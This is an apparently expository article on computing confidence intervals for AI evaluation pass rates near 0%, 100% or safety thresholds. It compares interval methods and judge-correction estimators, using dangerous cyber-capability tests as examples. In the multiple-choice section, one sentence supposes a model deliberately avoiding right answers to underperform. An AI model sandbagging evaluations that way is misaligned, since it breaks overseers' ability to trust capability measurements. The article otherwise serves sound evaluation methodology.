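# Confidence intervals for AI evaluation scores near a boundary or a threshold

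## What an evaluation score estimates, and what an interval promises

A confidence interval is a range of values computed from limited data, using a method whose intervals contain the unknown quantity at a stated rate over many uses. AI evaluators need these intervals because they use a small number of trials to estimate quantities such as how often a model completes a cyberattack, how often it gives harmful advice, or how much it helps a novice. The textbook methods work well when the estimate is near the middle of the possible range, but they can fail badly when it is at one end. Many of the results that matter for safety are at the end because the model has not yet done the dangerous thing.

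The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which a model must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 had ten attempts each. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its attempts. It was the first model to do so, which implies that Opus 4.6 failed all 10 of its own.

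Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, but its true success rate could still be above 0%. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, on average, will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.349), while a model that succeeds in half its attempts will almost never do so. Ten failures are therefore strong evidence against a success rate of 50%, weak evidence against 20%, and hardly any evidence against 5%. A confidence interval summarizes this evidence as a range of success rates, calculated by a method with a known error rate.

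### The observed score and the true score

A trial is one attempt that ends in success or failure. The observed score is the share of successes in the trials that the evaluator ran. The true score, written θ, is the share that the same model would reach if the evaluator could go on repeating the attempt forever under the same conditions. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, the chance of exactly k successes in n trials is

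P(k | θ) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] · θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Evaluators often publish the observed score as if it were θ. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for analysing evaluations, criticises most of the literature for treating a score as a deterministic measurement and reporting it without an error bar.

The true score depends on what counts as "the same conditions". AISI gave each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Its true score at 100 million tokens therefore differs from its true score at a billion, and an interval for the first does not apply to the second.

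A score on a benchmark of many questions can estimate performance on that fixed set of questions or on the wider universe of questions like them. The US standards institute NIST, in its document AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. He writes the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many answers and εᵢ is the random deviation of a particular answer from that average. The true score is then the mean of x over the super-population. An interval for generalized accuracy has to account for the random variation in both the questions and the answers. Ten runs of Opus 4.6 on one simulated network can only support a claim about that network, because they don't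 measure how much the model's results would vary from one network to another.

### What the 95% describes

The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s. He began with a procedure: a rule that assigns to every possible result x a lower end L(x) and an upper end U(x). The coverage of the procedure, for a given true score, is the probability that the interval will contain that score:

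coverage(θ) = P( L(X) ≤ θ ≤ U(X) | θ ).

In this formula θ is fixed, and the ends of the interval vary from one set of trials to the next. The confidence level, 1 − α, is the coverage that the evaluator promises, and it must hold for every possible θ because the true value is unknown. The evaluator can check this by simulation, using an approach like the one in *Comments on the Unified approach to the construction of Classical confidence intervals* (2007). For example, the evaluator can fix θ at 0.2, simulate thousands of evaluations of ten trials each, compute the interval for each one, and count how many contain 0.2, then repeat the process for other values of θ.

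A procedure undercovers where its coverage is below the stated confidence level and overcovers where its coverage is above it. In *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, the physicists Feldman and Cousins regard significant undercoverage at any true value as a serious flaw. They also see overcoverage as a drawback, because intervals that are wider than necessary exclude fewer false values. In their view, someone who wants to be wrong less than one time in ten should choose a confidence level above 90% rather than rely on overcoverage.

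The confidence level is not the probability that one finished interval contains the true value. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman (1937) considered an interval that came out as 1 to 2 and asked whether the true value lies inside it with the stated probability. He answered "obviously in the negative", because the true value is an unknown constant, like the thousandth decimal of π, and either lies between 1 and 2 or does not.

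*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the point with a deliberately silly procedure based on two observations of a continuous quantity. If the first observation is larger, the procedure reports an interval that contains every real number; otherwise it reports an empty one. Exactly half of these intervals contain the true mean, so this is a valid 50% procedure, but anyone who looks at a finished interval knows for certain whether it contains the mean.

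Morey and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on confidence theory to justify their interval estimates. That seems correct as a warning against treating the confidence level as a degree of belief about a single interval. But some decisions depend on the long-run error rate, plausibly including whether to clear a model as safe. If an evaluator clears a model only when a 95% upper limit falls below some danger level, a model whose true score is at or above that level will be cleared at most one time in twenty, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Neyman also pointed out that the cases need not resemble each other. As long as each interval comes from a valid procedure at the same confidence level, the share of intervals that contain the true value approaches that level over many different problems.

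A Bayesian credible interval gives the probability that θ lies in the specific interval computed. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of θ was before the test, updates it on the result, and reports a range that contains, say, 95% of the updated probability. That 95% is a degree of belief that depends on the prior, and it does not by itself guarantee any particular coverage.

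### Neyman's construction

Neyman found a way to construct a procedure that achieves its stated coverage for every θ, without knowing θ, by determining the interval for each possible result before looking at the data.

1. Fix one candidate value of the true score, say θ = 0.30, and compute the probability of every possible result under it. For ten trials there are eleven results, from 0 to 10 successes.
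2. Choose an acceptance region for that candidate: a set of results that will count as compatible with θ = 0.30, and that together have a probability of at least 1 − α if θ really is 0.30.
3. Repeat this for every possible value of θ. On a computer this means a fine grid.
4. Now run the evaluation, take the result, and collect every θ whose acceptance region contains it. Those values make up the confidence interval.

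Feldman and Cousins draw this as a chart with results along the bottom and candidate values up the side. Each acceptance region is a horizontal line segment at the height of its candidate. The evaluator draws a vertical line at the observed result and keeps the candidate value of every segment the line crosses.

By step 4, the interval contains θ exactly when the result lies in the acceptance region of θ. If θ is the true score, step 2 ensures that the result falls in that region with probability at least 1 − α, so the interval contains the true score with at least that probability.

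Step 2 does not specify which results go in the region, and upper limits and central intervals come from different choices. For an upper limit, the evaluator leaves out only the lowest results, up to a total probability of α, while for a central interval the evaluator leaves out results at both ends, up to α/2 at each. The table shows the resulting regions for ten trials at 95% confidence, with the probability of each region in brackets.

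| True score θ | Chance of 0 successes in 10 | Region for an upper limit | Region for a central interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.9% | 0 to 10 (100%) | 0 to 3 (98.7%) |
| 0.20 | 10.7% | 0 to 10 (100%) | 0 to 5 (99.4%) |
| 0.30 | 2.8% | 1 to 10 (97.2%) | 0 to 6 (98.9%) |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 2 to 10 (98.9%) | 2 to 8 (97.9%) |

The probabilities exceed 95% because successes come in whole numbers, and no set of possible counts has a total probability of exactly 95%. Statisticians accept the excess so that coverage never falls below 95%, a convention that Feldman and Cousins date to the 1930s.

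On a full grid, the upper-limit regions contain Opus 4.6's result of 0 successes for every θ up to about 0.26, so the 95% upper limit is 26%. The central regions contain it up to about 0.31, so the 95% central interval runs from 0% to 31%. The limits differ because an upper-limit region can leave out 5% on one side, while a central region can leave out only 2.5% on each side. In the row for θ = 0.30, ten failures have a 2.8% chance, so the upper-limit region excludes that result and the central region includes it.

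Both answers are valid 95% statements about the same ten failures. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives the general rule that the ends of a central interval at level 1 − α are the upper and lower limits at level 1 − α/2. The top of a 95% central interval is therefore a 97.5% upper limit, and a reader who sees "95%" without the type of interval cannot tell which of the two numbers is being reported.

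Many other regions would satisfy step 2. Feldman and Cousins stress that the evaluator may use any of them, as long as the data do not influence the choice. To settle the choice, Neyman looked for the system that covers false values as rarely as possible. He proved that for most commonly used probability models, no two-sided system is best against all false values at once. A best system exists more often when only one direction matters. The two-sided case remains unsettled, and researchers have proposed competing rules for it, including the likelihood-ratio rule of Feldman and Cousins.

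### The same regions as tests

An acceptance region also defines a hypothesis test. To test the claim that the true score equals 0.30, we check whether the result lies in the region for 0.30 and reject the claim if it does not. A true claim is then rejected with probability at most α. A confidence interval is therefore the set of values that such a test does not reject. *Optimization-based frequentist confidence intervals for functionals in constrained inverse problems* (2023) describes this link using a single set of compatible pairs, each made of a result and a parameter value. The results paired with a given value form its acceptance region, and the values paired with a given result form the confidence set.

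For Opus 4.6, the regions behind the upper limit reject a true score of 30% but not 20%. Treating the failure to reject 20% as support for it would be a mistake, because the regions do not reject 0% either and both values cannot be right. Cousins (2020), in *Examples of statistical practice in elementary particle physics*, discusses this error, usually called the fallacy of acceptance, and notes that it is easy to make when a test has little power. Ten trials give little power, so an interval that reaches down to zero does not show that the model is incapable of the attack.

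### Boundaries, thresholds and measurement limits

Evaluators speak loosely of a score being "near the limit", and the phrase can mean any of three situations that call for different remedies.

A boundary is a value that the true score cannot pass, such as 0 or 1 for a rate, so the construction has no rows beyond it. Cousins notes that when a quantity in physics cannot be negative, nobody would know how to write a simulation in which it was. The observed value can still fall beyond the boundary. Suppose that an automated judge looks for harmful outputs and averages three false alarms per run. If it flags one output in today's run, subtracting the expected three false alarms gives an estimate of minus two harmful outputs. A true value close to zero will produce negative estimates quite often, so this result does not mean that the data are wrong. The problem is with intervals, which near a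 boundary can shrink to a single point, extend past the boundary or contain no values at all.

Zero is not a boundary for uplift, the gain in people's success when they have a model's help, because the true value can be negative if the model misleads them.

A threshold, written τ, is a value inside the possible range at which a decision changes. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that completes an attack in 20% of attempts or more. The construction works at 20% as it does anywhere else, but it can be hard to collect enough evidence to show which side of the threshold the model's rate is on. Ten straight failures give an upper limit of 26%, which is too high to support the claim that the rate is below 20%. Fourteen would be enough, because a model with a 20% success rate would fail fourteen times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.044, just under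 the 5% allowed. Neyman treated one-sided estimation separately with this sort of question in mind. A buyer of manufactured goods, for instance, wants to know the highest share of defective items that a batch may contain, and has much less use for the lowest.

A measurement limit is a value beyond which the test cannot tell scores apart, although the true score may well lie there. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and the upper error bar on its horizon became very large. A model with a true horizon of 100 hours and one with 1,000 hours would both be expected to solve nearly everything in the suite. Their acceptance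 regions would be practically the same, so any result that fits one fits the other, and no choice of interval can separate them. Separating them requires longer tasks, since further runs on the same tasks would not help.

The same perfect record is at a boundary when used to estimate the success rate on those six tasks, because that rate cannot exceed 100%. When used to estimate the time horizon, which has no such maximum, the record is at a measurement limit.

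Tests can also stop being informative at the low end. The version of Mythos Preview that first beat "The Last Ones" never completed AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections of the network. An upper limit computed from those failures would apply to the rate of completing "Cooling Tower" from start to finish, not to what the model could do to the industrial equipment once it got there.

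## Intervals for a pass rate close to 0% or 100%

A model that fails a dangerous task in all 20 attempts might still have a true success rate of 10%. Neyman's construction gives a valid confidence interval for that rate, but evaluators usually calculate error bars with a quicker formula that is unreliable when the model has few or no successes.

A model that succeeds on k of n independent trials has an observed score of p̂ = k/n. Results near 100% can be handled the same way as results near 0%, because swapping successes and failures turns 20 out of 20 into 0 out of 20 and reflects the interval about 50%.

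### The Wald interval

A single trial scores 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is θ(1 − θ). Averaging n independent trials divides the variance by n, which gives p̂ a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent quantities roughly follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. The observed score should therefore fall within 1.96 standard deviations of θ about 95% of the time. The evaluator does not know θ, so the formula puts p̂ in its place under the square root:

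p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists Miller's paper on error bars among several recent works that recommend or use the interval for language models.

The problem comes from using the observed pass rate, p̂, under the square root. After 0 successes in 20 trials, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. It would be the same after only two failed trials, which don't prove that the model can never succeed.

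After 1 success in 20, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. The lower end is negative whenever p̂ is above zero but below z²/(n + z²). With 14 or more trials, this happens after one, two or three successes. Cutting the interval off at zero removes no possible true scores, but it leaves the upper end too low. A model with a true score of 15% has about an 18% chance of succeeding at most once in 20 attempts, yet the interval excludes 15%.

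Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real data. They computed Wald intervals for a LangChain benchmark of 20 questions, in which a model spells out strings using 26 tools that each type one letter. Some intervals had zero width and others went outside the range from 0 to 1. The same happened on a mathematics competition with 15 questions.

Textbooks often recommend the Wald interval only if nθ and n(1 − θ) are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, object that nobody can check this condition, because θ is unknown. Meeting the condition doesn't ensure good coverage either. With 40 trials and a true score of 0.5, both quantities equal 20, but the 95% interval covers the true score only 91.9% of the time.

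### Five alternatives

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but does not put p̂ under the square root. It takes each candidate θ in turn, works out the standard deviation that this θ implies, and keeps the candidate if p̂ is within z of those standard deviations. Take 0 successes in 20. A true score of 10% implies a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, so the observed 0% is 1.5 standard deviations away and 10% stays in. A true score of 20% implies 8.9 points, which puts 0% at 2.2 standard deviations, and 20% drops out. Solving (p̂ − θ)² = z²θ(1 − θ)/n for θ gives both ends at once:

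(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z/(n + z²)] · √(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4).

The centre moves from p̂ to the score the model would have if the evaluator added z² imaginary trials, about four, half of them successes.

The Agresti–Coull interval simplifies this idea by adding z²/2 successes and z²/2 failures to the data and then applying the Wald formula. With ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (k + z²/2)/ñ, the interval is p̃ ± z√(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ). At 95% confidence, this is close to adding two successes and two failures, which an evaluator can do by hand.

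The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities themselves, with no normal approximation. Its upper end is the value of θ at which k or fewer successes would have probability α/2, and its lower end is the value at which k or more would have probability α/2. This is the central interval that Neyman's construction produced for Opus 4.6's ten failures, where it ran from 0% to 31%. Software finds the ends from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters. If B(q; a, b) is the point below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the ends are

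B(α/2; k, n − k + 1) and B(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k).

When k = 0 the lower end is 0, and when k = n the upper end is 1.

The remaining two intervals are Bayesian. If the analyst's prior for θ is Beta(a, b), the posterior is Beta(k + a, n − k + b), so a and b act like successes and failures from earlier trials. The interval leaves out α/2 of the posterior probability at each end. The uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = ½ and puts more weight close to 0 and 1.

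The table gives the 95% two-sided interval from each method, before any cutting off at zero.

| Method | 0 successes in 20 | 1 success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Agresti–Coull | −2.9% to 19.0% | −0.9% to 25.4% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 11.7% | 0.5% to 21.1% |
| Uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

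The Agresti–Coull interval is a Wald interval on adjusted data, so it still goes below zero. However, it no longer shrinks to zero width, and its upper end is much higher than that of the unadjusted Wald interval.

After 0 successes, the uniform-prior interval excludes a pass rate of 0%, because it leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the probability, which covers the rates closest to 0. A model that cannot do the task would fail every time, and every interval computed for it would miss its true pass rate. The code that Bowyer and colleagues publish for this interval has this fault because it cuts both tails. Brown and colleagues avoid the problem in the Jeffreys interval by setting the lower end to 0 when k = 0. For the uniform prior, an analyst can leave out the whole 5% at the top, which gives a range from 0% to 13.3%.

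After 0 successes, the Jeffreys interval has a much lower upper end than the other four alternatives. Brown and colleagues point out that its upper end after k successes equals the Clopper–Pearson upper end for k − ½ successes. For 0 successes in 20 trials, this means using the Clopper–Pearson upper end for −½ successes. They consider this limit too small, and their modified version replaces it with the Clopper–Pearson value for 0 successes, which is 16.8%.

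### No successes: the exact limit and the rule of three

When k = 0, the upper limit needs only one line of algebra. A model with true score θ fails n times in a row with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The one-sided upper limit is the θ at which this probability has fallen to α:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = α, so θ = 1 − α^(1/n).

If a model fails all 20 of 20 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its pass rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. If it passes all n attempts, the lower limit is α^(1/n), where α is 1 minus the confidence level. For 20 passes out of 20 at 95% confidence, that is 86.1%.

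The rule of three approximates this formula. Since α^(1/n) equals e^(ln α/n), and 1 − e^(−x) is close to x when x is small, the upper limit is approximately −ln α/n. At 95% confidence, −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so the limit is roughly 3/n. For 100 failures, this gives 3%, compared with an exact limit of 2.95%. For 20 failures, it gives 15% rather than 13.9%, and for 10, it gives 30% rather than 25.9%. The approximation always overstates the limit, because 1 − e^(−x) is less than x when x is positive. At 99% confidence, the limit is roughly 4.6/n.

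A central interval allows an error probability of only α/2 at the top, so its upper end after n failures in n trials is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). At the 95% level, this is 16.8% for 20 trials and can be approximated by 3.7/n for larger n.

As with Opus 4.6's ten failures, an author could attach "95%" to either the one-sided limit or the top of the two-sided interval, and evaluation reports often don't say which they mean. Two laboratories with identical results could then appear to have found different levels of risk. When there are no successes, a reader who knows n can tell which limit was reported by calculating both. An evaluator can also get the higher number from a software default without noticing. SciPy, a scientific library for Python, returns a two-sided interval by default, so its "exact" 95% interval for 0 of 20 ends at 16.8%. An evaluator who wants the one-sided 95% limit from a two-sided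 routine can request a 90% interval and use only its upper end.

### What simulations found

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often these intervals contain the true score. They drew 100 true scores uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each score, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), for a total of 80,000. They computed intervals for each evaluation at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

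With 100 trials, the 95% Wald interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, the coverage one would expect from a multiplier of 1.78 instead of 1.96. The shortfall was larger with fewer trials. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also contained the true score less often than stated. If all 20 trials fail, every resample also contains 20 failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals stayed close to the stated level, and Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true score more often than stated. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

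The simulation's design favors the uniform-prior interval, though. It drew true scores from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees that the interval's average coverage equals its stated level. Bowyer and colleagues also tested other distributions, including some in which the model usually does very well or very badly. The Bayesian intervals' coverage in those tests was generally at least as good as the Wald intervals', which is a weaker result than matching the stated level.

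The Wald interval's coverage is much lower near 0% and 100% than its average over all true scores. A model with a true score of 1% has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of no successes in 100 trials. The Wald interval then shrinks to the single point 0% and misses the true score, so its coverage is about 63%, compared with an average of 92.5%. For 20 trials, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports average coverage of only 85.1%, with coverage near zero at the edges.

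In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (June 2026), Anglin simulated between 10 and 250 trials at fixed true scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The paper is about systems that sort texts into categories, for which the number of relevant trials can be much smaller than the dataset. For example, if a judge model must find harmful outputs, only the outputs that are actually harmful count as trials of its ability to find them.

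At a true score of 0.95, Anglin found that 95% Wald intervals had a coverage of 0.66 with 20 trials and 0.401 with 10. Coverage is that low with 10 trials because a model with a true score of 0.95 gets 10 out of 10 with probability 0.599, and the interval then runs from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true score. The Wilson interval did much better, but its coverage fell to 0.89 in the worst case, with 11 trials and a true score of 0.95. Agresti–Coull coverage never went below 0.925, and Clopper–Pearson coverage stayed at 0.95 or above, as the method guarantees. Anglin considers all three reasonable and prefers Agresti–Coull for its simplicity.

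But safety evaluations often involve scores closer to the boundary than 0.95. Brown and colleagues found that the coverage of the 95% Wilson interval drops to about 84% when the true score is about 0.18/n, which is 0.9% for 20 trials. With more trials, the drop occurs at a score closer to zero, but it doesn't disappear.

### Why coverage jumps about

Eleven trials is an especially bad number because successes come in whole numbers. There are only twelve possible results, so a method can produce only twelve different intervals. Coverage at a given θ is the total probability of the results whose intervals contain θ. If a change in θ or n moves θ into or out of a result's interval, coverage gains or loses the whole probability of that result.

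In Anglin's worst case, for example, there are 11 trials and the true score is 95%. The Wilson interval for 9 successes ends at 94.9%, so only 10 and 11 successes give intervals that contain the true score. Coverage is therefore 89.8%, the combined probability of those two results. With 12 trials, the interval for 10 successes ends at 95.3%, so 10, 11 and 12 successes all give intervals that contain the true score. Coverage rises to 98.0%, although the extra trial adds very little information.

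Much larger samples can have the same problem. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the true score is 0.5%, and the coverage of the 95% Wald interval rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. At 592 trials, the interval for a single success no longer contains 0.5%, because its upper limit is 0.4997%. The probability of getting exactly one success is about 15%, which accounts for the drop in coverage. An evaluator with 592 trials would probably assume the sample was large enough for the Wald interval.

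No formula removes the jumps entirely. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) notes that, because counts are discrete, no interval can have exactly the stated coverage at every θ. A method can keep coverage at or above 95% for every θ, which makes its average coverage higher than 95%, or it can let coverage vary above and below 95% and keep the average close to 95%.

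### Guaranteed coverage or coverage that is right on average

Statisticians disagree about which of these intervals to prefer. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on coverage of at least 1 − α at every true pass rate. They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 trials. In a published comment on their paper, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull, who devised the Agresti–Coull interval, also find Clopper–Pearson too conservative and prefer Wilson for practical work. Particle physicists face the same choice when estimating a detector's efficiency. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) concludes that Clopper–Pearson is correct when being conservative is essential, "but not in most practical cases", and favours Wilson.

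*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) is more favourable to guaranteed coverage. Some regulators require it. Pass/fail trials also often follow the binomial distribution, which weakens the usual argument that an approximate interval is good enough because the assumed distribution is itself only approximate. (For AI evaluations this depends on the trials being independent, which is doubtful when groups of questions resemble each other.) Thulin also calculates that a Clopper–Pearson interval is on average wider than a Wilson, Jeffreys or Agresti–Coull interval by about 1/n, which is about five percentage points with 20 trials and one point with 100. Shorter intervals with guaranteed coverage exist, but they tend to lose other desirable properties. For example, the 90% Blyth–Still–Casella interval can extend outside the 95% one for the same data.

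Coverage that is right on average seems good enough for a chart that compares many models on many benchmarks. No single interval matters much, the true scores are spread between 0% and 100%, and narrower intervals make the chart more useful.

A safety claim that a model's rate of harmful outputs is below a threshold relies only on the interval's upper limit, so the error that matters is an upper limit below the true score. Two-sided coverage also counts the opposite error, where the whole interval is above the true score. For example, the Wilson interval's coverage dips near a true score of 0.9% because one success in 20 produces this opposite error, which overstates the danger and would not lead anyone to clear an unsafe model. A method can also have good two-sided coverage even though its upper limit is too often below the true score. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial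 proportion* (2021) notes that Wilson's method looks better in the usual two-sided coverage plots than in one-sided ones.

The next table gives each method's one-sided 95% upper limit after 0 successes in 20 attempts. The last column gives the chance that a model whose true pass rate equals that limit would fail all 20 attempts. If this chance is above 5%, the limit is too low for 95% confidence.

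| Method | 95% upper limit | Chance of 20 failures at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| Uniform prior | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| Wilson | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| Jeffreys | 9.0% | 15.0% |

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a success rate of 10% or more. An evaluator who used the Jeffreys limit would clear a model after 20 straight failures. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would pass that test 12% of the time, more than twice the allowed rate. The Jeffreys interval's high average coverage doesn't prevent this, because accurate intervals for models at 40% do not reduce the number of wrong clearances at 10%.

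After 20 failures in 20 trials, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 13.9%, the lowest that any method with guaranteed 95% coverage can give. If a method gave 12% instead, a model with a true pass rate of 13% would fail all 20 trials with probability 0.87²⁰, or 6.2%, and the limit would be wrong each time, so coverage would fall below 95%. The same argument rules out any other limit below 13.9%. The Clopper–Pearson limit is therefore the natural choice for a safety claim based on zero successes, and an evaluator who needs a lower limit with the same guarantee has to run more trials.

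## How intervals come out empty, and how choosing their type afterwards makes them wrong

A raw pass rate is the number of successes divided by the number of trials, so it must lie between 0% and 100%. But evaluators often adjust it before they report it, for example by subtracting the successes a model would get by guessing. The adjusted score can be negative even when no true score could be, and an interval around it may then contain no possible value.

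### Corrected scores that leave the possible range

Suppose a model takes a multiple-choice test with four options per question. If it knows the answers to a share θ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected raw score is p = θ + (1 − θ)g, where g is the chance of a lucky guess, here 25%. Solving for θ and putting in the observed score p̂ gives the score corrected for guessing:

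θ̂ = (p̂ − g)/(1 − g).

A model that gets 22 of 100 questions right has a corrected score of (0.22 − 0.25)/0.75, or −4%. A model that guesses every answer at random will get fewer than 25 right, and so receive a negative score, 46% of the time.

Zero is a boundary here only if the model guesses at random on every question it can't answer. A model that tends to pick plausible wrong answers, or that deliberately avoids right ones to underperform, could have a true raw score below 25%. A corrected score far below zero may therefore be evidence that the assumption of random guessing is wrong.

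Judges need a similar correction. An AI judge that looks for harmful transcripts will flag some harmless ones (false alarms) and fail to flag some harmful ones (misses). Let h be the share of harmful transcripts that it flags and f the share of harmless ones. If a share θ of the transcripts is harmful, the judge should flag a share p = hθ + f(1 − θ). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the result for a failure rate as

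θ̂ = (p̂ − f)/(h − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. It is negative whenever the judge flags a smaller share than f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a judge that looks for similar comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper. In a calibration set with known answers, the judge flagged 61 of 70 similar pairs and 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so h was 87.1% and f was 3.2%. If a safety evaluator's judge had the same error rates and flagged 20 of 1,000 transcripts, the estimated harm rate would be (0.020 − 0.032)/(0.871 − 0.032), or −1.4%. The 2026 paper replaces negative estimates with zero.

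Reporting a negative estimate as 0% is reasonable for a single best guess, because 0% is the possible rate that best fits such data. But it hides how far below zero the estimate was, which can be a sign that the assumed false-alarm rate, f, is wrong. Three false alarms in 94 harmless cases are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9% (the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval). If f were 0.7%, the same 20 flags would imply a harm rate of about 1.5%.

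The false-alarm rate may also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that evaluators can reuse one calibration for several models only if the judge's error rates are the same on all of them. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when h − f is small. If h is 60% and f is 40%, each percentage point of error in the flagged share becomes five points in the estimate, so a judge that flags 38% of transcripts gives an estimated harm rate of −10%.

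*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in both the test transcripts and the calibration set, and truncates it to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that in calibration a judge raised 30 false alarms on 1,000 harmless transcripts and caught 90 of 100 harmful ones, and that it then flagged 15 of 1,000 new transcripts. The formula gives a 95% interval for the share of harmful transcripts from −3.2% to −0.1%, which truncation turns into 0% to 0%. The Wald formula gives the same zero-width interval after 0 successes. An adjustment like Agresti and Coull's prevents this collapse for raw pass rates, but the formula here includes such an adjustment and still collapses.

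The uncorrected flagged share always stays between 0% and 100%, but Lee and colleagues show that it overstates low rates and understates high ones. With h at 87.1% and f at 3.2%, it overstates any true rate below about 20%, and a model that never produced a harmful output would appear to produce one 3.2% of the time. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores give too many false positives. In one demonstration, a researcher using a real judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters would have published a spurious finding.

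Arawjo recommends a different correction, prediction-powered inference. The evaluator starts from the harm rate in a small set of transcripts that humans have labelled, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large test set and on the labelled set:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(p̂_test − p̂_labelled).

Here ȳ is the share of transcripts the humans found harmful, and λ is the weight given to the judge. Suppose the humans find nothing harmful in 200 transcripts, while the judge flags 3% of those and 1% of the test set. With λ = 1, as in the original method, the estimate is 0 + (0.01 − 0.03), or −2%.

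Later versions choose λ to reduce the variance. The usual formula makes λ proportional to the covariance between the human labels and the judge's flags, which is zero if no labelled transcript is harmful. The estimate is then exactly 0%, with a calculated standard error of zero, so the interval is again a single point. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) proves that its intervals have the stated coverage as both sets of data grow without limit, but this offers little protection when the labelled set contains no harmful examples. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, but at a true harm rate of 1%, 15 labelled transcripts would all be harmless 86% of the time.

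Estimates of uplift can also be negative. If 4 of 50 novices succeed with a model's help and 6 of 50 without it, the estimated uplift is −4 percentage points. An evaluator who assumes that help never hurts has to attribute this to chance. Otherwise, it could also mean that the help made novices less likely to succeed.

### A judge that raises three false alarms

An evaluator has 1,000 transcripts from a model and a judge expected to raise b = 3 false alarms on them. The evaluator treats this background figure as known because it comes from earlier runs on a very large number of harmless transcripts. For simplicity, assume the judge catches every harmful transcript. The unknown true score, μ, is the expected number of harmful transcripts per 1,000. The evaluator observes n flags without knowing which are false alarms.

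Each transcript has only a small chance of a flag, so n closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Its mean here is μ + b:

P(n | μ) = (μ + b)ⁿ e^(−(μ + b))/n!.

The standard 90% upper limit is the value of μ at which n or fewer flags would have a probability of exactly 10%. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014), a paper on how physicists use these limits, writes this condition as

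Σ (μ_up + b)ᵐ e^(−(μ_up + b))/m! = 0.10, summed over m = 0 to n.

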